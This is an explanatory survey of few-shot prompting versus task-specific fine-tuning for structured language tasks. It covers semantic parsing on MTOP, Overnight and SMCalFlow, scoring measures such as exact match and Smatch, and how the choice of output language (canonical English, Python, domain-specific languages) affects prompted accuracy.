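# Few-shot prompting versus task-specific training for structured language tasks

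## What is being compared when prompting is set against training?

In a structured language task, a computer turns ordinary language into output that follows a formal scheme, such as a database query, a logical formula, a news report with every person and company marked, or a graph of who did what to whom. For a long time, doing this well meant training a model on solved examples, often thousands of them. Since around 2020, developers have also been able to put a few solved examples in a large language model's input, add the new sentence, and take whatever the model generates next as the answer. Many researchers have compared the two methods, but their results often disagree, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each comparison held equal.

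### One sentence and its parse

Consider a request to a voice assistant: "I want to send Anthony Ford a video message." It comes from MTOP, a dataset of such requests, and Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *VERB-ICL*, give its reference answer as:

```
[IN:SEND_MESSAGE [SL:RECIPIENT Anthony Ford] [SL:TYPE_CONTENT video]]
```

The label after IN: names the intent, the action the user wants. The labels after SL: name slots, the details the assistant needs in order to act. The whole expression is called a meaning representation, and producing it from the sentence is called semantic parsing. *MTOP* (Li, Arora and colleagues, 2020) contains about 22,000 English requests of this sort across 11 domains, including alarms, recipes and weather, with 117 intents and 78 slots. The parse omits words such as "I want to" because the scheme discards all text outside the innermost slots, on the assumption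 that it adds nothing to the meaning.

The bracket notation comes from *Semantic Parsing for Task Oriented Dialog using Hierarchical Representations* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2018). The outermost label must be an intent, an intent may contain words and slots, and a slot contains either words or exactly one further intent. Requests can nest because a slot can contain an intent. To "call Zoey's wife", an assistant must first look up who Zoey's wife is, so a lookup intent sits inside the contact slot of the call intent. About 30% of the requests that Gupta and colleagues collected needed nesting.

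A person could understand the Anthony Ford parse without its final bracket, but the program that has to send the message couldn't run it, because the expression would be malformed. A wrong label can do more harm because the expression still runs. If SEND_MESSAGE were changed to GET_MESSAGE, the assistant would look for a message instead of sending one. Longer parses are also more likely to contain an error. If a model gets each token (a word or word fragment) right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get a 30-token parse entirely right only about 74% of the time.

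Labels and brackets also cause more errors than names do. Bai and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, with examples from a randomly chosen set of 64. The model got 737 of 1,000 MTOP test sentences wrong. The structure was wrong in 633 of those, which includes outputs too malformed to read. The other 104 had the right structure but a wrong word or span inside it.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

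A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, typically billions of numbers. Pretraining adjusts these numbers on a vast quantity of text, much of it from the web, until the model predicts that text well. Little of that text is likely to explain that "video" goes in a slot named TYPE_CONTENT, so the model has to get such conventions from examples of the task. These examples can be included in the prompt or used to train the model further.

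Few-shot prompting puts them in the input. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, set out the method with GPT-3, a model of 175 billion parameters. They gave it a few demonstrations, meaning solved input-output pairs, and allowed no change to its parameters. Typically they used 10 to 100 demonstrations, because that was how many fitted into the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could take in at once. With one demonstration they called the setting one-shot, and with only an instruction, zero-shot. The general name for the method is in-context learning. A prompt with three demonstrations might look like this:

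```
Translate each request into its parse.

Send Maria a photo. => [IN:SEND_MESSAGE [SL:RECIPIENT Maria] [SL:TYPE_CONTENT photo]]
Message Tom. => [IN:SEND_MESSAGE [SL:RECIPIENT Tom]]
Call Ben's sister. => [IN:CREATE_CALL [SL:CONTACT [IN:GET_CONTACT [SL:CONTACT_RELATED Ben] [SL:TYPE_RELATION sister]]]]
I want to send Anthony Ford a video message. =>
```

All three demonstrations are inventions in the MTOP scheme. The call to Ben's sister copies the structure of the real request about Zoey's wife, whose parse Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021) reproduce in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*. The model continues the text after the last arrow, one token at a time. Write *x* for the new sentence, *D* for the demonstrations and θ for the parameters. The output the system looks for is the most probable *y*:

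$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\; p_{\theta}(y \mid x, D), \qquad \theta \text{ frozen}$$

Fine-tuning puts the examples into the parameters. Starting from the pretrained θ, an optimiser goes through a training set *T* and adjusts the numbers so that the reference outputs become more probable. The result is a new set of parameters, θ*, and the demonstrations disappear from the input:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta'} \sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in T} -\log p_{\theta'}(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\; p_{\theta^{*}}(y \mid x)$$

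Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, liken prompting to an open-book exam and fine-tuning to a closed-book one. The analogy also fits when the computation happens. Fine-tuning takes a lot of computation once, before the first request, while prompting needs none up front but makes the model process the demonstrations for every request. But if the assistant's developers later add a new slot, they have to retrain a fine-tuned system, whereas a prompted one needs new demonstrations.

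### How to score an output

The strictest common measure is exact match, the share of outputs identical to the reference. Rubin and colleagues apply it to MTOP by comparing strings. Exact match is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it can count a correct answer as wrong. For example, a logical formula for flights that leave Washington and arrive in Atlanta can list the two conditions in either order without changing its meaning. *Combining Improvements for Exploiting Dependency Trees in Neural Semantic Parsing* (2021) therefore reports a tree-based match alongside exact match, so that a harmless reordering does not count as an error.

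Execution accuracy, also called denotation accuracy, avoids that problem by running the output and comparing answers. *Constrained Language Models Yield Few-Shot Semantic Parsers* (Shin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses it on Overnight, a dataset of questions to small databases. One of the questions is which January 2nd meetings Alice is attending. A query with its conditions in a different order returns the same meetings and correctly passes, though exact match would reject it. But a query that omits the date also passes if all of Alice's meetings in the test database fall on January 2nd. Execution accuracy can therefore count wrong queries as correct, and it applies only where the output can be run.

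Named entity recognition, the task of marking the people, places and organisations in a text, has no query to run, so it is usually measured by span F1. A predicted span counts as correct only if its boundaries and type are both right. Precision (P) is the share of predicted spans that are correct, recall (R) is the share of reference spans found, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). In *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) pool the span counts over all entity types before computing F1.

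Now suppose a model parses the Anthony Ford request almost correctly:

```
[IN:SEND_MESSAGE [SL:RECIPIENT Anthony Ford] [SL:TYPE_CONTENT video message]]
```

Exact match scores this as 0. Span F1 over the two slots scores it as 0.5, since one of the two predicted spans is correct and the system found one of the two reference spans. A system that made this mistake on every two-slot request would score 0% on exact match and 50% on F1. A system that parsed half of the requests perfectly and got both slots wrong in the rest would score 50% on both measures. The two systems have the same F1, although only the second is useful to someone who wants to send a message.

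The effect also appears in real results. Gupta and colleagues tested a grammar-based neural parser and a Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, on the same requests. The parser led by 6.3 points on exact match (78.5% to 72.2%), but by only 3.6 points on F1 over labelled brackets, a close relative of span F1 (90.2 to 86.6). A prompted model's F1 is therefore of little use for comparison with a trained model's exact-match score.

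Graphs need a measure of their own. Abstract Meaning Representation is a scheme that represents a sentence as a graph of concepts and the relations between them. Cai and Knight (2013), in *Smatch*, break each graph into triples and compute F1 over the triples. "The boy wants to go" yields six:

```
instance(w, want-01)   ARG0(w, b)   ARG1(w, g)
instance(g, go-01)     ARG0(g, b)
instance(b, boy)
```

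The first graph contains a wanting, a boy and a going. The boy does the wanting, the going is what he wants, and he is also the one who goes. "The boy wants the football" yields five triples, four of which match the first graph's six. Precision is therefore 4/5, recall is 4/6, and the Smatch score is 0.73, which is fairly high given that the second sentence leaves out the going. The variable letters are arbitrary, so the score is the best one obtainable over all pairings of the two graphs' variables. Trying every pairing is too slow for large graphs, so Cai and Knight use a search that improves a pairing step by step from several starting points.

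### Three counts of examples

"Few-shot" often describes only the number of labelled examples in each prompt, and the system may need more in total. The demonstrations in a prompt, the labelled pool they are drawn from, and the task-specific model's training set therefore need to be counted separately.

The pool of labeled examples can be much larger than the prompt because many systems pick new demonstrations for each input. A retriever searches the pool for examples similar to the input. Each prompt stays short, but someone has to label the whole pool. Rubin and colleagues draw their MTOP demonstrations from the full training set of about 16,000 examples. They also train the retriever on those examples, so the complete system includes task-specific training even though the language model stays frozen.

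Su, Kasai and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners*, complained that earlier work had hardly discussed this labelling cost. They fixed the number of labelled examples at 18 or 100. All 18 fit into a prompt, so at that setting the demonstrations and the pool are the same. The distinction matters because the size of the pool can greatly affect results even when the number of demonstrations stays fixed. Bai and colleagues always put eight demonstrations in the prompt, yet exact match on MTOP rose from 11.9% to 72.2% when the pool grew from 16 examples to the full training set.

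| Experiment | Demonstrations in a prompt | Labelled pool | Rival's training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues, Overnight | up to 20 | 200 per domain | 640 to 3,535 per domain |
| Shin and colleagues, Break | up to 20 | 25 to 1,000 | 44,321 |
| Zhang and colleagues, fixed demonstrations | up to 500 | the same examples | full training set |
| Zhang and colleagues, retrieved demonstrations | up to 500 | full training set | full training set |

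The Break dataset in the table contains complicated questions that a system must split into simple steps. Shin and colleagues report all these figures, but a reader who saw only "few-shot" in the title would not guess that the pool contained hundreds of examples.

All three counts can leave out some labelled data. Developers usually try several prompts and settings and keep whichever does best on held-out labelled examples. For SMCalFlow, a dataset of requests about calendars, weather and places, Shin and colleagues had a pool of 300 labelled examples and used another 250 to help develop their grammar and tune settings. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) examined what happens when no held-out examples are available. Choosing prompts by methods that need no extra labels was only marginally better than choosing at random, and far worse than choosing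 with held-out examples. They concluded that earlier work had significantly overestimated what language models could do from a few examples.

### What each comparison can show

Some experiments give both methods the same labelled data. Shin and colleagues fine-tuned BART, a much smaller pretrained model, on the same examples from which GPT-3's demonstrations were drawn. This comparison can show which system a developer with 200 labelled examples should build, but not whether prompting is the better way to learn from those examples. GPT-3 and BART differ in size and in pretraining, and either difference could explain the result. Shin and colleagues could not remove this confound because their access to GPT-3 did not include fine-tuning.

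Other experiments compare a prompted model that has a small pool of labeled examples with a model trained on all available data. The difference in accuracy estimates how much a team gives up by not paying for more annotation. If the trained model wins, though, its extra data may be the only reason. A tie is more informative, because the prompted model reached the same score with fewer labels.

To isolate the effect of the method, a comparison has to prompt and train the same model. Ghosh and colleagues did this with 18 open models of 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. They gave each model the same strings from an artificial language, either in the prompt or as training data, and judged each method at its best setting. They attribute the mixed results of earlier comparisons partly to unequal model sizes and numbers of examples, and partly to weak fine-tuning, in one case a single pass over the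 data. A limitation of their own design is that strings from an invented grammar have no meaning to parse. Using the same data also doesn't equalize computation, because the two methods do their computing at different stages.

The final comparison is between a small trained model and a far larger prompted one. Zhang and colleagues compare BERT, a small model from 2018, fine-tuned on full training sets, with prompted models that include GPT-4o and the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Size, pretraining and method all differ at once, so the result doesn't show why one side wins. It does show which system is more accurate, which is useful to a buyer who also considers what each answer costs to produce. When demonstrations are retrieved, the prompted model can draw on the full training set, as BERT does, but with a fixed set of 500 it has far fewer labels, so a tie with BERT is stronger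 evidence for prompting.

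## Can a handful of examples produce a working semantic parser?

In 2021, Shin and colleagues at Microsoft used GPT-3 to build semantic parsers from 200 or 300 labelled examples, and in one test from only 20. They wanted a quick way to build a prototype. The developer of a new assistant usually has no training data, and a rough parser helps to collect some because people can correct its output instead of writing every parse. They did not expect to match parsers trained on large amounts of data, but they came close on questions to small databases. On a harder set of conversations, their prompted parser got two thirds of the requests wrong, and a far smaller model fine-tuned on the same examples did better.

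### Parsing as paraphrase

Shin and colleagues had GPT-3 generate canonical utterances, which are stilted but readable English sentences that a program can convert into a meaning representation. They used English because GPT-3's pretraining data contained far more of it than of custom notation. For example, one question in the dataset reads "which january 2nd meetings is alice attenting" (typo in the original), and its canonical utterance is "meeting whose date is jan 2 and whose attendee is alice". The database query is much further from English. Its date condition alone is `(string date) (string =) (date 2015 1 2)`.

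The use of paraphrasing for semantic parsing predates GPT-3. In *Semantic Parsing via Paraphrasing*, Berant and Liang (2014) generated candidate queries for each question, used rules to write a canonical sentence for each query, and picked the sentence that best paraphrased the question. On one set of questions from web users, their system compared each question with an average of 1,423 candidate sentences. Shin and colleagues instead had GPT-3 generate the paraphrase directly, using a grammar to block any wording that could not be converted into a formal representation.

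The grammar is synchronous, meaning that every rule has an English half and a formal half. Shin and colleagues illustrate this with a toy language for buying coloured shapes, which includes these rules:

```
Command  ->  Buy a CShape    |   buy(CShape)
CShape   ->  green Shape     |   toGreen(Shape)
Shape    ->  box             |   square
```

The English halves of the three rules produce "Buy a green box", and their formal halves produce `buy(toGreen(square))`. To convert a canonical utterance, a program finds the rules that generate it and applies their formal halves.

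### From request to query

Suppose a user asks "how long is the weekly standup". The system first ranks the labelled examples by *p*(*x* | *x*ᵢ), the probability GPT-3 gives the new request *x* as a continuation of each example's request *x*ᵢ, and keeps up to 20 with the highest values. One of them might pair "when is the weekly standup" with "start time of weekly standup". Shin and colleagues also tried ranking with two ready-made sentence-similarity models, but saw too little difference to justify using them.

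With these demonstrations in the prompt, GPT-3 has to find the most probable canonical utterance among those that the grammar allows. If *C* is the set of allowed utterances, *D* the demonstrations and *g* the conversion into a meaning representation, the system looks for

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in C}\; p_{\theta}(c \mid x, D), \qquad \hat{y} = g(\hat{c})$$

The system approximates this maximum with beam search, which keeps the ten most probable partial sentences, extends each by one token, and again keeps the best ten. At every step, it discards tokens that could not lead to a sentence in *C*.

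For example, when asked for important meetings that last three hours, GPT-3 without the constraint produced a sentence beginning "meeting whose label is important", which is sensible English but which the grammar can't convert. With the constraint, it produced "meeting that is important and whose length is three hours", which was converted successfully.

### The tie on Overnight

The main test used Overnight, a dataset that Wang, Berant and Liang introduced in *Building a Semantic Parser Overnight* (2015). It covers eight domains, including calendars, basketball statistics and recipes. Wang and colleagues generated canonical utterances from a grammar and paid crowd workers to rephrase them as natural requests. The name refers to the recipes domain, which they built in the 24 hours before their submission deadline. Their parser, trained on most of the data, averaged 58.8% accuracy.

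Shin and colleagues drew 200 training examples at random for each domain and measured execution accuracy. The table gives unweighted means over the eight domains. The comparison method, which Cao and colleagues published in 2019, was then the best on this dataset.

| System | Labelled examples per domain | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, prompted | 200 | 76.5% |
| BART, fine-tuned | 200 | 76.1% |
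| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned | 200 | 73.2% |
| Earlier best method | 200 | 61.7% |
| Earlier best method | 640 to 3,535 | 80.2% |

Prompted GPT-3 beat the earlier method by about 15 points when both had equal data, and came within four points of that method trained on all the data. It matched the fully trained parser in the restaurants domain, at 84.0%, but scored 15 points lower in the social domain, which has questions about people's education, jobs and friends.

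The BART row matters more for the choice between prompting and training. BART has 406 million parameters, about 1/430 as many as GPT-3, but it did about as well after fine-tuning on the same 200 examples with the same grammar. GPT-3 was ahead in six domains and BART in two, but their averages differ by less than half a point. Both systems combined a pretrained model, an English-like target and a grammar that kept the output valid. Most of the improvement over the earlier method therefore came with that combination rather than with prompting. Prompting did depend on scale, though. When Shin and colleagues prompted GPT-2 without fine-tuning, the results were so poor that they dropped it.

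Later work with the same amount of data shifted the comparison slightly towards training. In *The Power of Prompt Tuning for Low-Resource Semantic Parsing*, Schucher, Reddy and de Vries (2021) used prompt tuning, which despite its name is a form of training in which an optimiser adjusts a short series of input vectors while the rest of the model stays frozen. With T5-xl, a model of about 3 billion parameters, they reached 79.1% on Overnight, averaged over five random draws of 200 examples. Fine-tuned baselines also varied with the details of training. Their BART model, fine-tuned to produce canonical utterances without a constraint, averaged 54.4%, whereas Shin and colleagues got about 72% from BART in the same setting.

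Overnight is also a favorable test for this method. Crowd workers wrote its requests by rephrasing canonical utterances, and *C* contained the reference answer to every test question. *On The Ingredients of an Effective Zero-shot Semantic Parser* (2021) points out that such paraphrases keep the linguistic patterns of the original sentences, while real users' phrasing varies more. According to *Symbolic Priors for RNN-based Semantic Parsing* (2018), most of the meaning representations in the test set also occur in the full training set, so published scores are probably too optimistic.

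Wang and colleagues also tested their parser on calendar queries that crowd workers invented freely, without a canonical utterance to start from. Their grammar could express only 52% of the 181 usable queries; many of the others used relative times, as in "What time is my next meeting?". The parser scored 46.3% on the queries that the grammar covered, against 74.4% on the ordinary calendar test, so it handled about a quarter of all the usable queries. GPT-3 is much better at paraphrasing than that parser, but it would have had the same limit on coverage, since no model can output a query that its grammar excludes.

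### Removing the grammar and the English

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Shin and colleagues had GPT-3 generate either canonical utterances or meaning representations, with or without the constraint. They repeated the experiment with BART.

| Output | GPT-3, calendar | GPT-3, mean of 8 domains | BART, calendar | BART, mean of 8 domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical utterance, constrained | 82% | 77.4% | 85% | 76.1% |
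| Meaning representation, constrained | 68% | 65.8% | 77% | 74.5% |
| Canonical utterance, unconstrained | 68% | 63.4% | 80% | 72.4% |
| Meaning representation, unconstrained | 50% | 50.6% | 76% | 72.1% |

Without the grammar and the English-like target, GPT-3 lost 32 points on the calendar domain and BART lost nine. Averaged over all domains, GPT-3 lost 27 points and BART lost four. Training on 200 examples was evidently enough for BART to learn most of the notation, while GPT-3, with at most 20 demonstrations in its prompt, needed both aids to make up the difference. A developer with 200 labelled examples and no grammar will therefore probably see a very different result from the tie on Overnight, since fine-tuned BART led by more than 20 points in that setting.

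In an example from Shin and colleagues, GPT-3 produced the right canonical utterance for "meetings that are not attended by alice". When it generated the meaning representation directly, it used `=` instead of `!=`, so the query selected meetings that Alice does attend. The researchers guess that copying "not" from the request was easier for the model than switching to an unfamiliar symbol.

GPT-3 was expensive to run, so its scores in this experiment come from random samples of the test sets. The calendar sample had 100 questions, which gives its score of 68% a margin of error of about nine points. The evidence that canonical utterances are a better output language than meaning representations is still fairly strong, because they scored higher in all eight domains when both were constrained. The benefit of the constraint is less certain, because the constrained runs also used beam search,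 while the unconstrained ones took the most probable token at each step. In a follow-up, *Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Language Models Trained on Code*, Shin and Van Durme (2021) found that beam search alone raised such a model's calendar accuracy from 73% to 80%.

### Twenty examples and five guesses

The evidence that a handful of examples is enough comes mostly from one further run, in which the labelled pool for each domain contained only 20 examples. All 20 fit in the prompt, so the system did not have to select among them. Accuracy averaged 69.3%, down from 77.4% with a pool of 200. It fell from 84% to 60% on recipes and from 82% to 67% on calendar, but stayed at 80% on basketball and rose by two points on publications, though that rise is probably noise. The 69.3% average is still impressive, since the best earlier method reached 61.7% with ten times as many examples.

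But the system relied on a hand-written grammar as well as the 20 examples. *From Paraphrasing to Semantic Parsing* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests a grammar without any labelled requests, combining it with a general paraphrasing model trained on pairs of equivalent questions from the web and then adapted with synthetic data. This parser averaged 57.6% on Overnight. Its models differ from GPT-3, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a grammar and a good paraphraser provide most of the performance even without labelled examples.

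A prototype can also be useful when its best guess is wrong. If it displays several candidate parses, a person can choose the right one faster than they could write it. Shin and colleagues therefore counted how often the correct parse appeared among GPT-3's top five outputs. With 200 labelled examples, it appeared 98% of the time on the calendar sample. The two failures were mistakes in the dataset, and the model had interpreted both requests correctly.

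Errors in the reference answers also lowered the ordinary score. Shin and colleagues checked the 18 calendar questions that their best system got wrong. Eight were real errors, seven were correct answers marked wrong because of a faulty reference, and three depended on whether a phrase such as "after 10am" includes 10am exactly. Counting those seven as correct would raise the score from 82% to 89%. Wang and colleagues found inaccuracies in 17% of a small sample when they built the dataset, so reference errors probably lower the scores of trained parsers too.

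### Compound questions and conversations

Shin and colleagues ran the same procedure on two harder datasets. In Break, the question "What color are a majority of the objects?" becomes four steps: find the objects, find their colours, count the objects of each colour, and choose the colour with the highest count. The canonical version writes these steps on one line with nested brackets. The constraint for Break required only that the output use words from the question or a fixed list of function words and that its brackets balance, so it still permitted plenty of nonsense.

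With 200 labelled examples, prompted GPT-3 matched the reference decomposition on 24% of questions and fine-tuned BART on 22%. Systems trained on the full training set reached 42%. On a smaller sample of questions, GPT-3's score rose from 20% with a pool of 25 examples to 31% with 200, but only to 32% with 1,000. With 200 examples, GPT-3 scored 31% on this sample and 24% on the full set of questions, so the sample was easier and its scores are useful only for comparison with one another.

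On the SMCalFlow conversations, prompting did clearly worse than fine-tuning. With the same 300 labelled examples, prompted GPT-3 got 32% of the programs right and fine-tuned BART got 42%. Even a BART that generated programs directly, without a grammar, got 30%. The original SMCalFlow system had reached 73% after training on 133,821 examples, though it could also use the earlier turns of each conversation, which Shin and colleagues left out.

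Shin and colleagues do not explain why GPT-3 fell behind here and not on Overnight. One likely reason is the variety of the programs. The researchers chose the 300 examples so that every supported function appeared at least once. Fine-tuning uses all 300, but a prompt includes only 20. If the ranking misses the one example of a rare function, GPT-3 has no demonstration of how to express it.

A grammar can also take a lot of work to write, as it did for SMCalFlow. The dataset came without one, so Shin and colleagues had to reconstruct the types of its functions and write an English template for each. Some combinations of templates produced awkward English, such as "delete id of event" for a request to delete an event, and they defined 15 extra functions to handle such cases. Some sentences were also ambiguous and converted into more than one program. In "Create a meeting after the meeting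 with Bob", for example, Bob could be attending either meeting. Their rules for choosing between the candidates picked the right program about 90% of the time, so some correct paraphrases still led to wrong answers. By contrast, Wang and colleagues needed only half an hour to write the word list for recipes, where a general grammar for database questions already existed.

Prompting still fell short when more labelled data was available. *BenchCLAMP* (Roy, Thomson and colleagues, 2022), a larger comparison by several of the same researchers, returned to SMCalFlow. It again put up to 20 retrieved demonstrations in GPT-3's prompt and constrained the output of both models to valid programs.

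| Labelled examples | GPT-3, prompted | BART, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 33.0% | 42.5% |
| 5,000 | 45.0% | 71.4% |
| Full training set | 52.0% | 83.0% |

The GPT-3 scores come from only 100 test questions and could be off by about ten points, but the gap on the larger training sets is far wider. Part of that gap arises because the fine-tuned models saw more of the preceding conversation. Without any of it, a fine-tuned T5-large still reached 72.9% on the full training set, about 21 points above GPT-3. Roy and colleagues found the same pattern on MTOP's assistant requests. With 500 examples, GPT-3 scored 50.0% and BART scored 61.7%. With the full set, GPT-3 scored 64.0% and BART scored 85.3%. A larger pool can supply GPT-3 with more relevant demonstrations, but the prompt has room for only 20 of them, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn from every example in the pool.

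## Does it matter what language the model is asked to write?

Shin and colleagues found that switching from canonical utterances to meaning representations reduced the accuracy of prompted GPT-3 far more than that of fine-tuned BART. If unfamiliar notation is the reason, a prompted model should do best when the target language resembles its pretraining text, and developers could improve accuracy just by choosing such a language. Later experiments mostly support choosing the language this way, though resemblance to pretraining text is only part of the explanation.

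### A model pretrained on code

If GPT-3 did better with canonical utterances because its training data was mostly English, a model also trained on a lot of code should benefit less from them. Shin and Van Durme tested this with Codex, a model related to GPT-3 whose training data included code from GitHub. They reused Shin and colleagues' labelled examples and retrieval method, and constrained the output of both models.

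| Model and output | Overnight calendar | SMCalFlow |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, canonical utterance | 81% | 34.0% |
| GPT-3, meaning representation | 68% | 24.5% |
| Codex, canonical utterance | 86% | 35.5% |
| Codex, meaning representation | 86% | 34.5% |

GPT-3 scored 13 points lower on one dataset and 9.5 points lower on the other when it wrote meaning representations instead of English. Codex scored the same on the first and one point lower on the second. These samples are small (100 and 200 requests). On the full evaluation sets, Codex did slightly better in English, by 3.5 points on Overnight (78.5% to 75.0%) and 1.2 on SMCalFlow (34.2% to 33.0%). For most developers, that gain won't justify writing an English template for every function.

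Both datasets use Lisp-like languages, which have nested brackets with the function name first and are not common on GitHub, so general training on code seems to have been enough. But Codex also wrote the canonical utterances a little better than GPT-3, which the hypothesis doesn't predict, so part of its lead may come from being the stronger model.

On Overnight, Codex matched fine-tuned BART when both wrote meaning representations (75.0% to 74.5%), whereas GPT-3 had trailed BART by nearly nine points. On SMCalFlow, even Codex's better score was about eight points below BART's 42%, so unfamiliar notation was not the main reason that prompting did worse there.

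### Graphs written as Python

Madaan, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners*, moved the output towards the pretraining text instead. In one of their tasks, the model receives a goal and has to produce a graph of steps, with arrows showing which steps must come before others. They rewrote each graph as a Python class. In their format, a short invented plan for posting a letter looks like this:

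```
class Tree:
    goal = "post a letter"
    def __init__(self):
        # nodes
        write_address = Node()
        buy_stamp = Node()
        drop_in_postbox = Node()
        # edges
        write_address.children = [drop_in_postbox]
        buy_stamp.children = [drop_in_postbox]
```

Nobody needs to run this program. Python is only a way of writing the graph down, and a script converts the result back.

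Madaan and colleagues compared Codex, given 15 demonstrations, with a T5 model fine-tuned on the full dataset of about 3,500 scripts. Codex's steps overlapped more with the wording of the reference (a BLEU score of 25.2, against 23.8), but its graphs needed slightly more edits to match the reference graphs (2.10 on average, against 1.89). In a second test, the models received the steps and predicted only the arrows between them. Codex reached an F1 of 56.2, while T5 scored 51.9 after training on 100 examples, 60.2 after 1,000 and 75.7 after the full set. Codex with 15 demonstrations therefore matched T5 trained on somewhere between 100 and 1,000 examples. Madaan and colleagues present the result as a win over fine-tuning, which is fair for the wording of the steps but not for the arrows.

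They also separated the effect of the code-trained model from the effect of the Python format. These are the F1 scores for arrows:

| Model | Graph as plain text | Graph as Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 43.1 | 49.3 |
| Codex | 44.5 | 56.5 |

Switching to Codex gained barely a point when graphs were written as text, but seven points when they were written as Python. We would expect this if the match between pretraining and output matters, and not just the quality of either. The pattern is less clear on another of the paper's tasks, which asks for a graph explaining how an argument supports or counters a belief. Switching from text to Python raised the share of graphs that conveyed the right stance from 7.1% to 15.4% for GPT-3 and from 18.2% to 23.7% for Codex, so GPT-3 gained more despite having seen less code in training.

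### Python in place of a domain-specific language

Most semantic parsing datasets come with a domain-specific language, a small formal language built for one application. Bogin, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Code to Improve In-context Learning for Semantic Parsing*, replaced three of these languages with Python. Take the request "Make an appointment in Central Park on Friday." In Dataflow, the language of SMCalFlow, it becomes:

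```
(Yield :output
  (CreateCommitEventWrapper :event
    (CreatePreflightEventWrapper :constraint
      (Constraint[Event]
        :location (?= #(LocationKeyphrase "Central Park"))
        :start (Constraint[DateTime]
          :date (?= (NextDOW :dow #(DayOfWeek "FRIDAY"))))))))
```

In Python, the same request can be written as:

```
friday = DateTimeClause.get_next_dow(day_of_week="Friday")
api.add_event(Event(location="Central Park", starts_at=[friday],
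                    subject="Appointment in Central Park"))
```

A model that has read a lot of Python will have met thousands of calls of this shape. Only the names of the classes and methods are new, and a second change to the prompt supplied those. Bogin and colleagues put a domain description before the demonstrations, consisting of the application's own definitions with the working code left out:

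```
class Person:
    name: str
    def find_team_of() -> List[Person]: ...
    def find_manager_of() -> Person: ...
```

They wrote equivalent descriptions for the original languages, mostly in plain English. They gave GPT-3.5 ten randomly chosen demonstrations and measured execution accuracy. The datasets were SMCalFlow, Overnight's social domain and GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography. The hardest test used SMCalFlow requests that combine making an appointment with looking someone up in the company hierarchy, such as scheduling drinks with one's boss. The demonstrations covered these skills only separately.

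| Prompt | GeoQuery | Overnight, social | SMCalFlow | SMCalFlow, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original language | 37.6% | 34.0% | 42.9% | 7.3% |
| Original language, described | 61.0% | 38.8% | 40.7% | 20.7% |
| Python | 72.6% | 62.8% | 58.0% | 28.0% |
| Python, described | 84.4% | 64.5% | 69.2% | 66.7% |

The abstract gives the rise in the last column as 7.9% to 66.5%, slightly different from the detailed results.

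On the new combinations, the description alone added 13 points and Python alone added 21, but the two together added 59. This makes sense because ten demonstrations can't show every function, so a model that writes flawless Python will still fail if it needs `find_manager_of` and the prompt doesn't include it. A description of Dataflow supplies the missing functions, but the model still has to work out an awkward syntax. On GeoQuery the two changes overlapped, adding 23 and 35 points separately and 47 together. On Overnight, which has a small domain, Python accounted for nearly all of the gain.

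Comparing shorter descriptions shows which facts the model was missing. A bare list of names raised Python's score on the new combinations from 28.0% to 46.9%. Listing each class's methods and attributes raised it to 65.6%, and including the type of every value added only one more point.

Scores on this test varied a lot with the choice of demonstrations, and the best result had a standard deviation of about 11 points over three random draws. A gain of 59 points is too large to be explained by this variation, but smaller differences in the same column are less certain. With five demonstrations, the two changes together raised the score of StarCoder, a smaller open model, from 0.7% to 33.2%, though neither change helped it much alone.

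Some of the remaining errors involved workplace terms rather than the output language. When asked to arrange drinks with "boss", GPT-3.5 searched the directory for a person with that name. In another request, it missed that someone's "skip" is their manager's manager. A larger group of errors came from misusing the described functions. Bogin and colleagues examined 78 failures and found that 42 of the programs would not run, some because they used a value the application didn't define.

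### Common languages and languages that look like code

Python's advantage could come simply from how common it is in pretraining text. Bogin and colleagues checked this by comparing languages of very different popularity. JavaScript makes up 19.6% of the Stack, a large collection of GitHub code, while Python makes up 2.5% and Scala 0.1%. With descriptions in the prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 81.1% in JavaScript, 83.1% in Python and 83.5% in Scala on GeoQuery's development questions. It scored only 73.1% in SQL, which is more common than Python in the Stack, and 61.9% in the dataset's original language.

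OpenAI has not published GPT-3.5's training data, so the Stack is only a rough guide to it. Scala makes up 0.1% of the Stack's roughly three terabytes, which is still a large amount of text, about three gigabytes. The comparison therefore shows that more text stops helping beyond some point, but not how a model performs in a language with almost no training text.

Dataflow-Simple is a better test of that. It is an existing simplification of Dataflow that writes the Central Park request as `CreateEvent(AND(at_location(Central Park), starts_at(NextDOW(FRIDAY))))`, and hardly any pretraining text can contain it. With a description, GPT-3.5 scored 63.9% on the new combinations when writing Dataflow-Simple, compared with 22.0% for the original Dataflow and 72.4% for Scala. A rare language that looked like ordinary code therefore gave most of the benefit of a popular one.

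Shortening a language doesn't have the same effect. Bogin and colleagues stripped redundant keywords and brackets from Overnight's query language, which made the programs 42% shorter, but accuracy with a description stayed at about 38%. Dataflow-Simple is shorter than Dataflow, but it also uses function calls in the style of popular programming languages and has fewer functions to choose from. Either of the last two differences could explain its success. The same doubt applies to the Python results, because the Python version of SMCalFlow also left out some rarely used functions.

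Python also lets a program store intermediate results in named variables. When Bogin and colleagues compressed the demonstrations into single lines, accuracy on the new combinations was 60.4%, compared with 70.0% when the demonstrations were written in steps. Even the single-line version scored far higher than Dataflow, so working in steps explains only a small part of the gap between Python and Dataflow.

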